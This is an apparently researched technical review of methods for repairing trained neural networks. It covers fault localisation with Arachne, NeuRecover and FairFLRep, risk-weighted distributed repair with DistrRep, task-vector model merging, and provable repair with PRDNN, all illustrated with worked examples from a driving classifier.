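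The method also worked on a text model that sorted tweets about airlines by sentiment. It reduced the number of negative tweets that the model mislabelled as neutral. Human annotators had tended to be sure of their labels for the tweets it corrected, while the tweets it failed to correct were more often ambiguous.

### Search or gradient

A population search can waste computation. With 100 proposals, 100 rounds and 205 pictures, the 2019 version may run the network about two million times to set a handful of weights. A gradient would show which way to change all of those weights at once. I-REPAIR, which also changes selected weights, uses gradient updates instead.

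The search has an advantage over gradient methods because it can directly optimize the number of failures fixed. This number stays the same while a weight changes slightly, then jumps when a picture crosses into another class, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gradient methods have to lower a smooth loss instead, which may not fix more failures. In the tests of the later Arachne, gradient training restricted to the weights Arachne had selected hardly changed the networks. *Arachne* suggests that gradient descent had trouble with an uneven loss, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

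### What a suspicion score establishes

A high score identifies a useful place to search. It does not establish that the weight caused the failure.

The car's classifier shows the difference. It gives the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle a score of 2 for "pedestrian" and 2.2 for "rider", which corresponds to a probability of 55% for "rider". The weight of 2, which leads from h₁ to "pedestrian", has a gradient score of 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 and a forward impact of 2. The weight of 1.5, which leads from h₂ to "rider", has a gradient score of 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 and a forward impact of 1.2. The weight of 2 is higher on both measures, so the 2019 version would try to change only that one. Raising it to 2.3 corrects this picture but causes the half-hidden rider to be classified as a pedestrian, with 2.3 against 2.05. A repair that gets all three of the earlier pictures right has to change an earlier layer,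 which this version doesn't search. The weight of 2 scored highly because changing it would change the answer, and that would be true wherever the error came from.

The selection also depends on which failures are in F. In 30 runs by Sohn and colleagues against the cat-as-dog mistake, Arachne selected about five weights per run and 86 different weights in total. Without any overlap, the total would have been about 160, and Sohn and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the scores work. But if five particular weights caused the mistake, the runs would probably have overlapped more.

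Testing whether the scores find the true cause of a fault requires a network where that cause is known. For the later version of Arachne, the experimenters made one by adding noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of the test answers changed, then checked how highly Arachne ranked that weight. On the Fashion-MNIST network, which sorts pictures of clothes, Arachne ranked the altered weight above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.4% for the gradient score alone and 47% for a random order.

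This result is good, but less precise than it looks. That network has about 79,400 weights, so on average about 440 ranked above the damaged one, though a few bad runs may account for much of that average. By comparison, Arachne changed only about eight weights in this network. The experimenters also picked the damaged weight from those with an above-average effect on the output, which makes it easier to find using gradients. They acknowledge that in practice several weights contribute to a failure together.

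Other methods, such as the one in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, take their scores from techniques for explaining networks. These scores also need a separate test before anyone can conclude that they identify causes.

### Using the training history to avoid regressions

The 2019 version of Arachne selects weights using only the network's failures, so it may select weights that many correct answers depend on. In *NeuRecover*, Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) try to avoid such weights by examining how the network changed during training. Training introduces errors as well as correcting them. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the tenth and last pass through the training data corrected the answers for an average of 907 of the 10,000 test pictures and introduced errors on 734 others.

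NeuRecover compares the saved weights from the last two passes. It looks for weights that meet three conditions:

1. They changed a lot during the last pass.
2. They have a high gradient score and a high forward impact on the pictures that the last pass spoiled.
3. They are not among the weights with high scores on the pictures that the last pass corrected.

A particle swarm then searches for new values. NeuRecover changes the fitness function to use the share of F that is fixed and the share of P that stays correct, instead of the raw counts. For P it chooses the passing images with the largest errors, which are closest to being misclassified, on the grounds that protecting these should protect the others too.

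Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on nine combinations of network and dataset, stopping training after five and after ten passes through the training data. Arachne's code was not public, so they wrote their own version from the 2019 paper. That version made up to 40% of the previously correct answers wrong, while NeuRecover always made less than 10% wrong.

The training history may be only part of the reason NeuRecover breaks few correct answers. When run with Arachne's fitness formula, NeuRecover broke more than 9% of the correct answers on seven of the nine networks. With its own formula, it broke less than 9% on eight of them and less than 2% on five. Leaving out either of the conditions based on training history had less consistent effects, and on some networks it reduced the damage.

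The comparison with retraining is closer. For general repair, retraining corrected more failures on all nine networks and usually gave better accuracy, but NeuRecover was more useful against a single kind of mistake. On CIFAR-10, the target was cats labelled as dogs. One network misclassified about 339 cats, as dogs or as something else. NeuRecover corrected about 16 of them and broke about 40 correct answers, while retraining corrected about 59 and broke about 400. Both also corrected errors outside the target, so overall accuracy rose by 0.3 points with NeuRecover and 1.2 points with retraining.

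So retraining produced the better classifier by most measures. Tokui and colleagues argue that the 400 new errors may matter more for a safety-critical product, because engineers must examine each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If nobody will examine them, the argument for NeuRecover is much weaker.

### A lighter version at Fujitsu

NeuRecover needs weights saved during training, and Fujitsu had kept none for its car-picture classifier. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore used NeuRecoverLite, which selects weights that score highly on failing pictures and leaves out those that also score highly on passing ones. Half of the particles in its search start from the original weights, so some of the first proposals break nothing.

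They tried 66 combinations of settings, running each ten times. Doubling the set of passing pictures from 500 to 1,000 led to more regressions, although an engineer might expect a larger set to give better protection. The constant that rewards keeping correct answers was 6, so each newly misclassified picture lowered the score by 6/500 = 0.012 with the smaller set and only 0.006 with the larger, while the reward for fixing a failure stayed the same. The constant should therefore be raised when the set is enlarged.

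Results also depended on what needed repair. Partly hidden cars were harder to fix without regressions than cars seen from the front or back, perhaps because a car can be hidden in so many ways. Since every fixed failure earned the same reward, the search favoured the easy ones. But at an informal workshop held by Tokui and colleagues, practitioners from more than ten companies wanted some mistakes, such as misreading a stop sign, to count for more. Distributed repair addresses this by taking risk into account when it merges its patches.

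### Unequal errors between groups

A network may need repair because it makes more mistakes about some people than others. A car's classifier might miss children more often than adults, for example. The later version of Arachne was tested on a classifier that guessed gender from photographs and did worse on women, who made up only 22% of the pictures. The repair narrowed the gap, but mostly by raising the error rate on men from under 3% to 5.6%, while the rate on women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%.

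Openja, Arcaini and colleagues (2025), in *FairFLRep*, build the comparison between groups into both steps. When the classifier predicts gender and the concern is also gender, each weight's score is

W₁ × (women misclassified) / (1 + men misclassified) − W₂ × (women classified correctly) / (1 + men classified correctly)

where each phrase in brackets stands for the weight's gradient score or forward impact on those pictures. W₁ works out as the women's error rate divided by the men's, and W₂ as the men's accuracy divided by the women's. If the network misclassifies three of five women and one of five men, W₁ is 3 and W₂ is 2. FairFLRep computes this once with gradients and once with forward impacts, takes the Pareto front as before, and runs a particle swarm on the result.

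The search looks for weights that lower the fitness, a measure of unfairness such as the difference between groups in how often they receive a given answer. A classifier that gave everybody the same answer would score perfectly on that measure. Because the fitness does not include accuracy, an engineer must check it separately. Openja and colleagues report that FairFLRep preserves accuracy while improving fairness.

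On most of their image datasets, FairFLRep reduced unfairness more than Arachne did, and its results varied less between runs. Arachne sometimes left a network less fair than before. A hybrid, built to find out which step mattered, combined Arachne's way of choosing weights with FairFLRep's fitness function. It usually beat Arachne but did worse than FairFLRep, so choosing weights by group seems to help. There were exceptions, such as one set of face photographs on which the hybrid did better than FairFLRep on two of the four fairness measures.

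### Repair before training is complete

Engineers usually repair a network after training has finished, but in 2024 researchers also tried repair before training was complete, when there are more mistakes to correct. Sohn and colleagues noticed that their patches for single failures sometimes raised overall accuracy, and suggested that stopping training early had left room for improvement.

However, further training would also correct many of those mistakes. Tokui and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison because they cover the same nine combinations after five and ten passes through the data. Repairing the five-pass networks with NeuRecover raised accuracy on five combinations, by at most 0.3 points, and lowered it on the other four. Five more passes of ordinary training raised accuracy on all nine, by 0.4 to 6.9 points, so finishing the training was clearly better for overall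 accuracy. Early repair would make more sense for a particular mistake that further training tends not to correct, but this comparison did not measure that.

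## Distributed repair: separate fixes merged into one network

A classifier usually makes several kinds of mistake, some more dangerous than others. Arachne and similar methods can search for one fix to all of them, but in *Distributed Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Li Calsi, Duran and colleagues (2023) point out that this approach performs worse when there are several kinds of misclassification to repair, and that it ignores differences in risk. Their method, DistrRep, searches for a separate patch for each critical kind of misclassification, then merges the patches into one network according to how dangerous each kind is.

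### Why a single search struggles

Arachne did far better at repairing a single kind of mistake than a random mixture. Part of the difficulty may be that the gradients from opposite mistakes can cancel, so that the localisation step misses a weight involved in both. Suppose the car's classifier labels the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle (h₂ = 0.8) as a rider, and also labels a distant rider (h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0.5) as a pedestrian. For the weight of 1.5, which leads from h₂ to "rider", the gradient is 0.44 on the pedestrian's picture and −0.28 on the rider's. Both are fairly large, but their average is only 0.08, so a search over both pictures would rank this weight as unimportant. A separate search on each picture would flag it both times.

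Repairing all mistakes together can also favour common ones over rare ones. If 90 of 100 failures are trucks labelled as cars and 10 are missed pedestrians, a weight that affects only the pedestrians gets a tenth of the score it would get from the pedestrian failures alone. The search for new values has the same bias, because every corrected picture counts equally and there are far more trucks to correct.

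Dividing the failures leaves each search with fewer failing pictures to work with, and it requires someone to decide in advance which kinds of mistake deserve a search.

### How DistrRep works

DistrRep starts with a trained network, a set of labelled pictures for the repair, and a score called the *repair evaluation metric*, or REM. As Ishikawa and Arcaini (2023), in *深層ニューラルネットワークに対する分散型修正技術 DistrRep*, explain, REM combines the error rates for several kinds of mistake into one number that takes risk into account. A simple score of this type would be

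total risk = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + r_k e_k

where e₁ is the error rate for one kind of mistake and r₁ is its risk level. A repair should lower this total. Ishikawa and Arcaini report their results as improvements in REM, so higher figures are better.

The repair then has four stages:

1. **Splitting.** DistrRep sorts the failing pictures into a separate set for each kind of mistake that REM includes. The correctly classified pictures form a set of passing inputs.
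2. **Localisation.** For each kind of mistake, it looks for the weights most strongly suspected of contributing to it.
3. **Search.** It searches for better values for those weights. This produces several repaired networks, each specialised in correcting one kind of mistake.
4. **Merging.** A further search combines the specialised networks into one, guided by REM.

DistrRep uses the same localisation and search steps as earlier methods such as Arachne, but adds a division step before them and a merge step after.

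*Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (2023), a press release from the National Institute of Informatics, the Japanese institute behind the method, describes the selected weights as "causes of each misperception type". Splitting the failures by type may give clearer suspicion scores, but a high score doesn't establish a cause. In slides from December 2023, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, Ishikawa (2023) mentions explainable AI, which might point out the part of an image that led to a cancer diagnosis, but the project concentrates on techniques that let engineers take concrete action.

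Making the patches separately also has a weakness, because each one is designed for the original network but has to work alongside all the others in the merged network. A project poster by Ishikawa, Yoshioka and colleagues (2023), *eAIプロジェクト 自動運転の安全性に向けたAI修正技術*, describes a similar problem within a single search. As the search changes the network, the fault can "shift", so that the weights selected at the start are no longer the right ones. A follow-up method, Adaptive Repair, therefore repeats the localisation during the search, and it did better than a search that localised only once. The poster doesn't combine Adaptive Repair with DistrRep, but the fault could shift in the same way when DistrRep merges its patches.

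### The driving experiment

Li Calsi and colleagues tested DistrRep on three networks, using pictures of individual objects cut from BDD100K, a public collection of driving scenes. A working group that included people from car companies drew up the safety benchmark, which sorts 12 kinds of misclassification into three risk levels. The misclassifications include labelling a person as a rider and labelling a train as a bus.

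The comparison included four forms of retraining. They used either the repair pictures alone or the repair pictures together with the original training data, and either an ordinary loss or one weighted by risk. It also included Arachne in its usual form and a version that aimed to improve REM. Ishikawa and Arcaini give these results for one of the three networks, EfficientNetB7:

| Method | Average change in REM | Lowest and highest change in REM | Average change in accuracy (points) |
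|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on repair data | +0.33 | −1.09 to +1.20 | +0.13 |
| The same, with risk-weighted loss | +0.17 | −1.14 to +1.36 | −0.05 |
| Retraining on repair and training data | +0.87 | +0.28 to +1.37 | +0.22 |
| The same, with risk-weighted loss | −0.18 | −1.51 to +0.63 | −0.35 |
| Arachne | −1.09 | −2.57 to +1.03 | −11.77 |
| Arachne aimed at REM | +1.44 | +0.38 to +2.94 | −18.30 |
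| DistrRep | +7.57 | +6.79 to +8.42 | −5.80 |

DistrRep's worst result on REM was more than twice as good as any other method's best. Several other methods also made small gains, so Ishikawa and Arcaini's statement that only DistrRep improved REM is slightly too strong.

Adding risk to a method's objective was not enough to match DistrRep. Retraining did no better with a risk-weighted loss than with an ordinary one. Arachne did improve when it optimised REM, but it gained only about a fifth as much as DistrRep and lost three times as much accuracy. Arachne and DistrRep were optimising the same score, so most of DistrRep's advantage probably comes from how it searches. Some of it could come from searching more, because DistrRep runs a search for each kind of mistake and another for the merge.

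As REM improved, accuracy fell by 5.8 points, or about 580 more mistakes in every 10,000 pictures. Ishikawa and Arcaini conclude that DistrRep suits cases where safety comes first, but that depends on which mistakes the repair adds. A classifier with ten labels can make 90 kinds of misclassification, and REM is calculated from only 12 of them, so it stays the same however often the other 78 occur. The trade may be a good one if the new mistakes are trucks labelled as buses, but REM would not reveal any dangerous confusions that the working group left out.

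### When two patches disagree about a weight

An invented example shows why merging separate fixes is difficult. It reuses the car's classifier with a new set of pictures, all with h₁ = 1. The classifier outputs "rider" when h₂ times its weight, which is now 1.5, is more than 1.

| Pictures | Number | h₂ | Correct when the weight is | Correct now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians wheeling bicycles | 6 | 0.8 | below 1.25 | no |
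| Pedestrians beside parked bicycles | 8 | 0.7 | below 1.43 | no |
| Pedestrians with pushchairs | 10 | 0.6 | below 1.67 | yes |
| Riders half hidden by vans | 20 | 0.75 | above 1.33 | yes |
| Distant riders | 10 | 0.5 | above 2 | no |

Suppose labelling a pedestrian as a rider has risk level 5 and labelling a rider as a pedestrian has risk level 3. For simplicity, this example calculates total risk from the number of mistakes instead of their rates. The classifier makes 14 mistakes of the first kind and 10 of the second, so its total risk is 14 × 5 + 10 × 3 = 100.

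One search tries to correct the pedestrians and another tries to correct the riders. Each counts a corrected failure as ten times as important as a passing picture, as the later Arachne usually does. The pedestrian search lowers the weight to 1.2, which corrects all 14 pedestrians but breaks the 20 half-hidden riders. The rider search raises it to 2.1, which corrects the 10 distant riders but breaks the 10 pedestrians with pushchairs. The merged network can have only one value for this weight. Here are three ways to choose it:

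| Merging rule | Weight | Pedestrians labelled as riders | Riders labelled as pedestrians | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 1.5 | 14 | 10 | 100 |
| Average the two patches | 1.65 | 14 | 10 | 100 |
| Let the riskier error win | 1.2 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Search again for the lowest total risk | 1.4 | 6 | 10 | 60 |

Averaging the two patches changes none of the network's answers, because the patches largely cancel out. Weighting the average by risk level gives a value of 1.54, which also changes no answers. Giving priority to the patch for the riskier error removes every mistake about pedestrians but adds 20 about riders. A new search can find 1.4, a value in neither patch, which corrects eight mistakes about pedestrians and introduces no new ones.

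DistrRep's merge belongs to this last type, since it uses optimisation guided by REM. If there were only one suspect weight, a single risk-weighted search would work just as well. With dozens, there are too many combinations to try, and the separate patches give the final search promising places to look. This may be why DistrRep did so much better than Arachne aimed at REM.

### Who decides how dangerous a mistake is

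The best merge in the example depends on the risk levels. If a rider labelled as a pedestrian had risk level 1 instead of 3, a weight of 1.2 would give a total risk of 30 and a weight of 1.4 would give 40. The search would then choose 1.2, which makes 30 mistakes about riders but avoids six about pedestrians. The choice changes once the more dangerous mistake counts more than about 3.3 times as much as the other.

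Risk levels are usually rough categories, so level 5 may not be exactly five-thirds as bad as level 3. If each level meant ten times the harm of the one below, a missed pedestrian would count a hundred times as much as a missed rider, and the search would again choose 1.2. An engineer who multiplies error rates by the level numbers is therefore making a safety decision, perhaps unintentionally.

Ishikawa and colleagues' poster gives two examples of how the project assigns risk levels. If the classifier mistakes a pedestrian in front of the car for a motorcyclist, the car may fail to brake and may hit the pedestrian. This error has risk level 5. If the classifier mistakes a motorcyclist for a pedestrian while another vehicle is close behind, the car may brake needlessly and be struck from the rear. This error has risk level 3.

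These levels describe a whole driving situation, including what the car does with the label. A car that braked equally for pedestrians and motorcyclists would need different levels, even with an identical classifier. The classifier in the experiment received only a cut-out picture of each object, which gives no information about a vehicle behind the car. Repair can therefore make a given confusion less common, but it can't make the network avoid that confusion specifically when another vehicle is following closely.

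The poster also lists an error rate for each mistake and whether that rate is acceptable. The more dangerous mistake has an acceptable rate of 4%, and the less dangerous one has an unacceptable rate of 35%. A simple weighted total would ignore whether each rate is acceptable. Suppose a repair lowered the 35% rate to 25% but raised the 4% rate to 9%. The total would improve, because 3 × 10 is more than 5 × 5, but the car would miss more than twice as many pedestrians. To prevent this, an engineer could set a maximum rate for each mistake and minimise the total risk only among repairs that stay within those limits.

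The two accidents on the poster also harm different people. Missing a pedestrian endangers someone outside the car, while braking needlessly endangers the people inside it and in the vehicle behind. Car companies know a lot about how such accidents happen, but weighing one group's safety against another's is not a purely technical question. Other fields sometimes have a published threshold to start from. Openja and colleagues, whose FairFLRep repairs unfair classifiers, cite US hiring guidelines under which a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the favoured group's.

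DistrRep needs priorities among the classes before it can run. In their comparison, You and colleagues did not test it on the handwritten digit and face datasets because neither came with a ranking of its classes. For CIFAR-10, they followed the method's public code and gave priority to vehicles. They also advise against using DistrRep where fairness matters, in case it introduces bias. A method that deliberately protects some classes more than others carries that risk, but their advice mentions the face dataset, on which they had not tested DistrRep.

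### Conflicts between different weights

Patches can conflict even when they change different weights. Suppose one patch lowers the weight from h₂ to "rider" from 1.5 to 1.2, as before. The other leaves that weight unchanged and raises the weight from h₁ to "rider" from 1 to 1.3. The pedestrian score is 2 for each picture, and the rider score has to be above or below it, depending on the picture.

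| Rider score for | Original | First patch only | Second patch only | Both patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian wheeling a bicycle (h₂ = 0.8) | 2.20, wrong | 1.96, right | 2.50, wrong | 2.26, wrong |
| Distant rider (h₂ = 0.5) | 1.75, wrong | 1.60, wrong | 2.05, right | 1.90, wrong |

Each patch corrects its own picture, but the network with both patches gets both pictures wrong. The patches don't disagree on any weight, so the only way to discover this conflict is to run the merged network on the pictures.

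More generally, write δ_A and δ_B for the changes that two patches make to all the weights, and L_A for the loss on the failures that patch A corrects. If δ_B is small, adding it to a network that already has patch A changes this loss by about

∇L_A(θ + δ_A) · δ_B

where ∇L_A is the gradient of that loss. The fixes add up when this number is near zero or negative, and the same holds with A and B exchanged. The trouble comes when it is large and positive. Fixes for mistakes on opposite sides of one boundary, such as pedestrians labelled as riders and riders labelled as pedestrians, are likely to conflict. A fix for trains labelled as buses has a better chance of leaving the pedestrians alone, though it can still affect them if it changes an early layer.

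### Task vectors and model merging

Researchers who work on large models have studied the same problem under the name *model merging*. A *task vector* is a fine-tuned network's weights minus the weights it started from, so it is a patch that covers the whole network. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues added several task vectors to one network:

θ_merged = θ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k)

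where each τ is a task vector and λ sets how strongly to apply them. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, on eight image-classification tasks. Networks that combined two task vectors kept 98.9% of the separate networks' accuracy on average. The best network with all eight kept 91.2%, so the fixes interfered more as their number grew.

Engineers can also subtract a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency. This repair is unusual because the engineer supplies examples of the fault and doesn't have to write correct answers.

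*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) tries to reduce the interference in three steps. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector, typically the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then totals the proposed increases and decreases separately and picks the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages the changes in that direction and ignores the others. On the same type of eight-task test with a small CLIP model, plain averaging of the networks gave an accuracy of 65.8%, adding task vectors gave 70.1% and TIES gave 73.6%. Eight separate networks averaged 90.5%. With a larger CLIP model, the gap between TIES and separate networks shrank from about 17 points to about 8.

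These rules were not designed to reduce risk, and in the one-weight example they increase it from the original 100. The pedestrian patch changes the weight by −0.3 and the rider patch changes it by +0.6. Adding both in full gives a weight of 1.8 and a total risk of 150. TIES would choose the larger change, which gives a weight of 2.1 and a total risk of 120. The size of a change reflects how far the weight had to move, not how dangerous the mistake was. Scaling each task vector by its risk level would still favour the riders here, since 3 × 0.6 is more than 5 × 0.3. The example exaggerates how often these rules would fail, because large networks have many more weights with which to work around such a conflict.

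*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) gives a condition for combining task vectors without loss. Each vector must change the network's output only for inputs from its own task. A patch for missed pedestrians, for example, should leave the answers for all other pictures unchanged, which is close to what any good repair has to do. The condition is easier to meet for tasks with clearly different inputs, such as reading house numbers and classifying satellite photographs, than for two kinds of mistake about the same street scenes.

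Later work looks for conflicts among combinations of weights rather than individual weights. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) breaks each layer's changes into directions and keeps the strongest. Compressing the changes to a tenth of their size this way preserved 99% of the accuracy, which suggests that each task needs only a few directions. The method then adjusts the directions so that those for different tasks overlap less.

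These refinements may not help with language models. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six merging methods on four open models, with 12 fine-tuned versions of each. Only simple addition of task vectors reliably improved performance. The methods designed to reduce interference usually made the models considerably worse. A rule that resolves conflicts well in image classifiers may therefore fail in other networks, and an engineer would need to test the merged network on the failures that each patch was meant to correct.

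### Repair divided between several parties

In *federated learning*, several organisations train a shared model. Each trains it on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights. *Federated Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Li Calsi, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) applies federation to repair.

Distributed repair could be useful to car companies. A company in a snowy country and one in a crowded city will collect examples of different failures, and both may be unwilling or not allowed to share pictures of people in the street. Each could make its own patch, but the patches would have to work together in one network, and neither company could check this on the other's pictures.

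A risk-weighted merge could work under these conditions, at least in principle, because the companies' mistake counts can be added together. Each company would run a proposed network on its own pictures and report only how many mistakes of each kind the network made. A coordinator could multiply the totals by the risk levels and choose between proposals without seeing the pictures. This would take a lot of computation, since a search with 100 proposals in each of 100 rounds would require every company to test about 10,000 networks. The companies would also have to agree on the risk levels, which could be harder than in a single firm if they design their cars to react differently to the same label.

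### Keeping the fixes separate

*NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) avoids conflicts between weights in another way, by combining the answers of separate networks instead of merging their weights. It makes an *expert* for each output class, which is a version of the network repaired to do well on that class.

*NNrepair* finds the new weights with a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions. For the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, the change to the weight of 1.5 must be below −0.25. For the half-hidden rider in the first section, with h₂ = 0.7, the change must be above about −0.07. No change meets both conditions, so a solver would fail on a single network. With separate experts, the pedestrian expert has to meet only the first condition and the rider expert only the second.

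The conflict returns when the experts' answers are combined. If the pedestrian expert has a weight of 1.2 and the rider expert keeps 1.5, the pedestrian expert labels both pictures "pedestrian" and the rider expert labels both "rider". Both pictures get the same pair of votes, although their correct labels differ. The rule for combining the votes would need other information, such as each expert's confidence.

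Usman and colleagues tried *NNrepair* on classifiers for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. The solver found a repair for each expert within a minute. Accuracy improved most where a network had one systematic weakness. It rose by up to 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, where an attacker had tampered with the training pictures to plant a backdoor, and by up to 10.40 points on adversarial pictures, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. Repairing the poisoned network lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.11 points, leaving it at 95.5% or higher.

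The gains in general accuracy were much smaller. The best repair added 0.20 points to a lower-quality digit classifier, 0.02 to a better one and 0.16 to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Usman and colleagues observe that the improvement seems to shrink as the original network gets better. One change can correct many of the failures a backdoor causes because they share an origin, but a good classifier's remaining mistakes may have little in common.

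Combining answers can also merge repairs made by quite different methods. You et al. note that Apricot and HybridRepair, a method that selects new pictures for people to label, correct largely different failures. The researchers suggest letting the repaired networks vote, with more weight for the more confident ones, but consider the best way to combine such methods an open question. Voting also means running several networks on every picture, which may be too slow for a car. If the experts differ only in their last layer, they can share the rest of the computation.

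*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) avoids voting by choosing a patch for each input. Its method, PatchPro, deals with adversarial attacks. Each patch is a small added component that covers the neighbourhood of one known picture, which is every version of that picture that differs from it by no more than a fixed amount. A separate *indicator* checks whether an input falls inside a neighbourhood and, if so, switches on the matching patch. Patches for different neighbourhoods therefore don't need a common value for any weight. A verification program can check every possible input inside a neighbourhood, so the repair there can come with a proof. For inputs outside all the neighbourhoods, the choice of patch is a guess about which one will help most.

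## Repairs that come with a proof

PatchPro belongs to a family of methods that try to prove that a repair works. Testing a network on 10,000 pictures shows only how it handles those pictures, while a proof can also cover untested inputs within the specification.

### Guarantees for a list and for a region

A *pointwise* guarantee covers a finite list of inputs. For each input, the specification sets a condition on the network's scores. For the photograph of the pedestrian wheeling a bicycle, the "pedestrian" score must be higher than the "rider" and "car" scores.

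An engineer could check this by running the repaired network on the list, so the guarantee is mainly useful in the search for a repair. If fine-tuning fails to correct every picture, a different learning rate might still have worked, and Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that gradient descent can never rule this out. Their method, PRDNN, is designed either to find weights that meet every condition or to prove that no change to the chosen layer can meet them all.

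A *region* guarantee covers every input in a continuous set, such as all versions of a photograph in which no pixel has changed by more than 5%. Testing can't check every input in such a set because there are infinitely many.

### Why ReLU networks are easier to repair

A ReLU neuron is *off* when its activation is zero and *on* otherwise. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a series of weighted sums, so its output is a linear function of its input. The inputs that share a pattern form a *linear piece*. A piece is an interval if the network has one input variable, and a flat-sided region called a *polytope* if it has more.

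The three-neuron network from the first section, which Sotoudeh and Thakur use as their running example, computes

h₁ = ReLU(−x), h₂ = ReLU(x), h₃ = ReLU(x − 1)

y = −h₁ − h₂ + h₃

Between −1 and 0, only h₁ is on and y = x. Between 0 and 1, only h₂ is on and y = −x. Between 1 and 2, h₂ and h₃ are both on, and y = −x + (x − 1) = −1.

A line segment stays within a range if both its ends do. Similarly, a linear function's outputs stay within flat-sided limits across a whole polytope if they do at its corners. A condition on infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to a condition on finitely many corners.

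A fixed pattern also makes the output a linear function of the weights in any single layer, so the conditions on the output become linear inequalities in the weight changes. Finding the smallest change that satisfies them is a *linear program*, a standard problem with fast solvers.

But changing a weight can also change the pattern for some inputs, as doubling the weight from x to h₃ did in the first section.

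### A repair worked by hand

PRDNN avoids this problem by keeping two copies of the network. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines which neurons are on. The *value channel* computes the output, using the on-off pattern from the activation channel. Before the repair, the two copies have identical weights and give the same answers as the original network. The repair changes one layer of the value channel, so the linear pieces stay where they were.

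In Sotoudeh and Thakur's example, the repaired network must meet two conditions:

| Input | Original output | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | between −1 and −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | between −0.2 and 0 |

Let Δ₂ be the change to the weight from x to h₂, Δ₃ the change to the weight from x to h₃, and Δ₄ the change to the constant in h₃. The neuron h₁ is off at both inputs, so changing its weight would have no effect. At 0.5 only h₂ is on, and at 1.5 both h₂ and h₃ are on, which gives

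N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

The linear program is then to minimise |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄| subject to

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The first line requires Δ₂ to be between 0.6 and 1. A larger Δ₂ would make the second line harder to satisfy, so the best choice is 0.6. The second line then requires 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ to be at least 1.7. Each unit of Δ₃ contributes 1.5 and each unit of Δ₄ only 1, so the smallest change uses Δ₃ alone, at 1.7/1.5, or about 1.133. The total change is about 1.73.

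Both outputs meet the specification:

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8

N′(1.5) = −1 − 0.9 + 1.7 = −0.2

The same changes would fail in an ordinary network, where the larger weight would turn h₃ on at about x = 0.47 instead of x = 1. At x = 0.5, h₃ would add 0.067 to the output and raise it to −0.733, outside the required range.

The separation also introduces a jump that the original function didn't have. At x = 1, where h₃ turns on, the repaired output goes from −1.6 to about −0.47. This doesn't violate the specification, which covers only 0.5 and 1.5, but Fu and Li criticise PRDNN for introducing such jumps and for doubling the number of weights.

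### From two points to a whole interval

Suppose instead that the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. This interval includes parts of two linear pieces, which meet at 1. PRDNN checks the ends of both parts: 0.5, 1 approached from the left, 1 approached from the right, and 1.5. It must check 1 from both sides because the repair could create a jump there.

The upper limit at 0.5 requires Δ₂ to be at least −0.2, and the lower limit at 1 from the left requires it to be at most −0.2, so Δ₂ must be exactly −0.2. With no other change, the output is −0.4 at 0.5, −0.8 at 1 from either side, and −0.7 at 1.5. The output is linear between these points, so it is within the limits everywhere in the interval.

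The method for single points works with any common activation function, because PRDNN can replace the function with its tangent line at each listed input. The method for regions requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

### PRDNN on larger networks

Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest test used SqueezeNet, the image classifier from the first section, cut down to nine classes. The network correctly labelled 18.6% of 752 photographs of a kind that image classifiers often mislabel. They tried to make it label all 752 correctly by changing a single layer, and tested ten layers in turn. PRDNN succeeded on seven layers, ran out of time on one and proved that no such repair existed for the other two. The least damaging repair took about eight and a half minutes and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 points. Fine-tuning all the weights also corrected every mistake, but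 took over an hour and reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by at least 13.4 points.

The test on regions used a digit classifier with 88,010 weights and 100 of the clear-to-foggy lines described in the first section. The lines crossed so many linear pieces that PRDNN had to check 16,024 points. Repairing the second layer took 11 minutes, and the network then read every image on all 100 lines correctly. The proof did not cover other foggy digits, where accuracy rose from 19.5% to 62.4%. The better of two fine-tuning runs reached 79.5% on those digits in under two seconds, and it reduced accuracy on clear digits only slightly more than PRDNN did.

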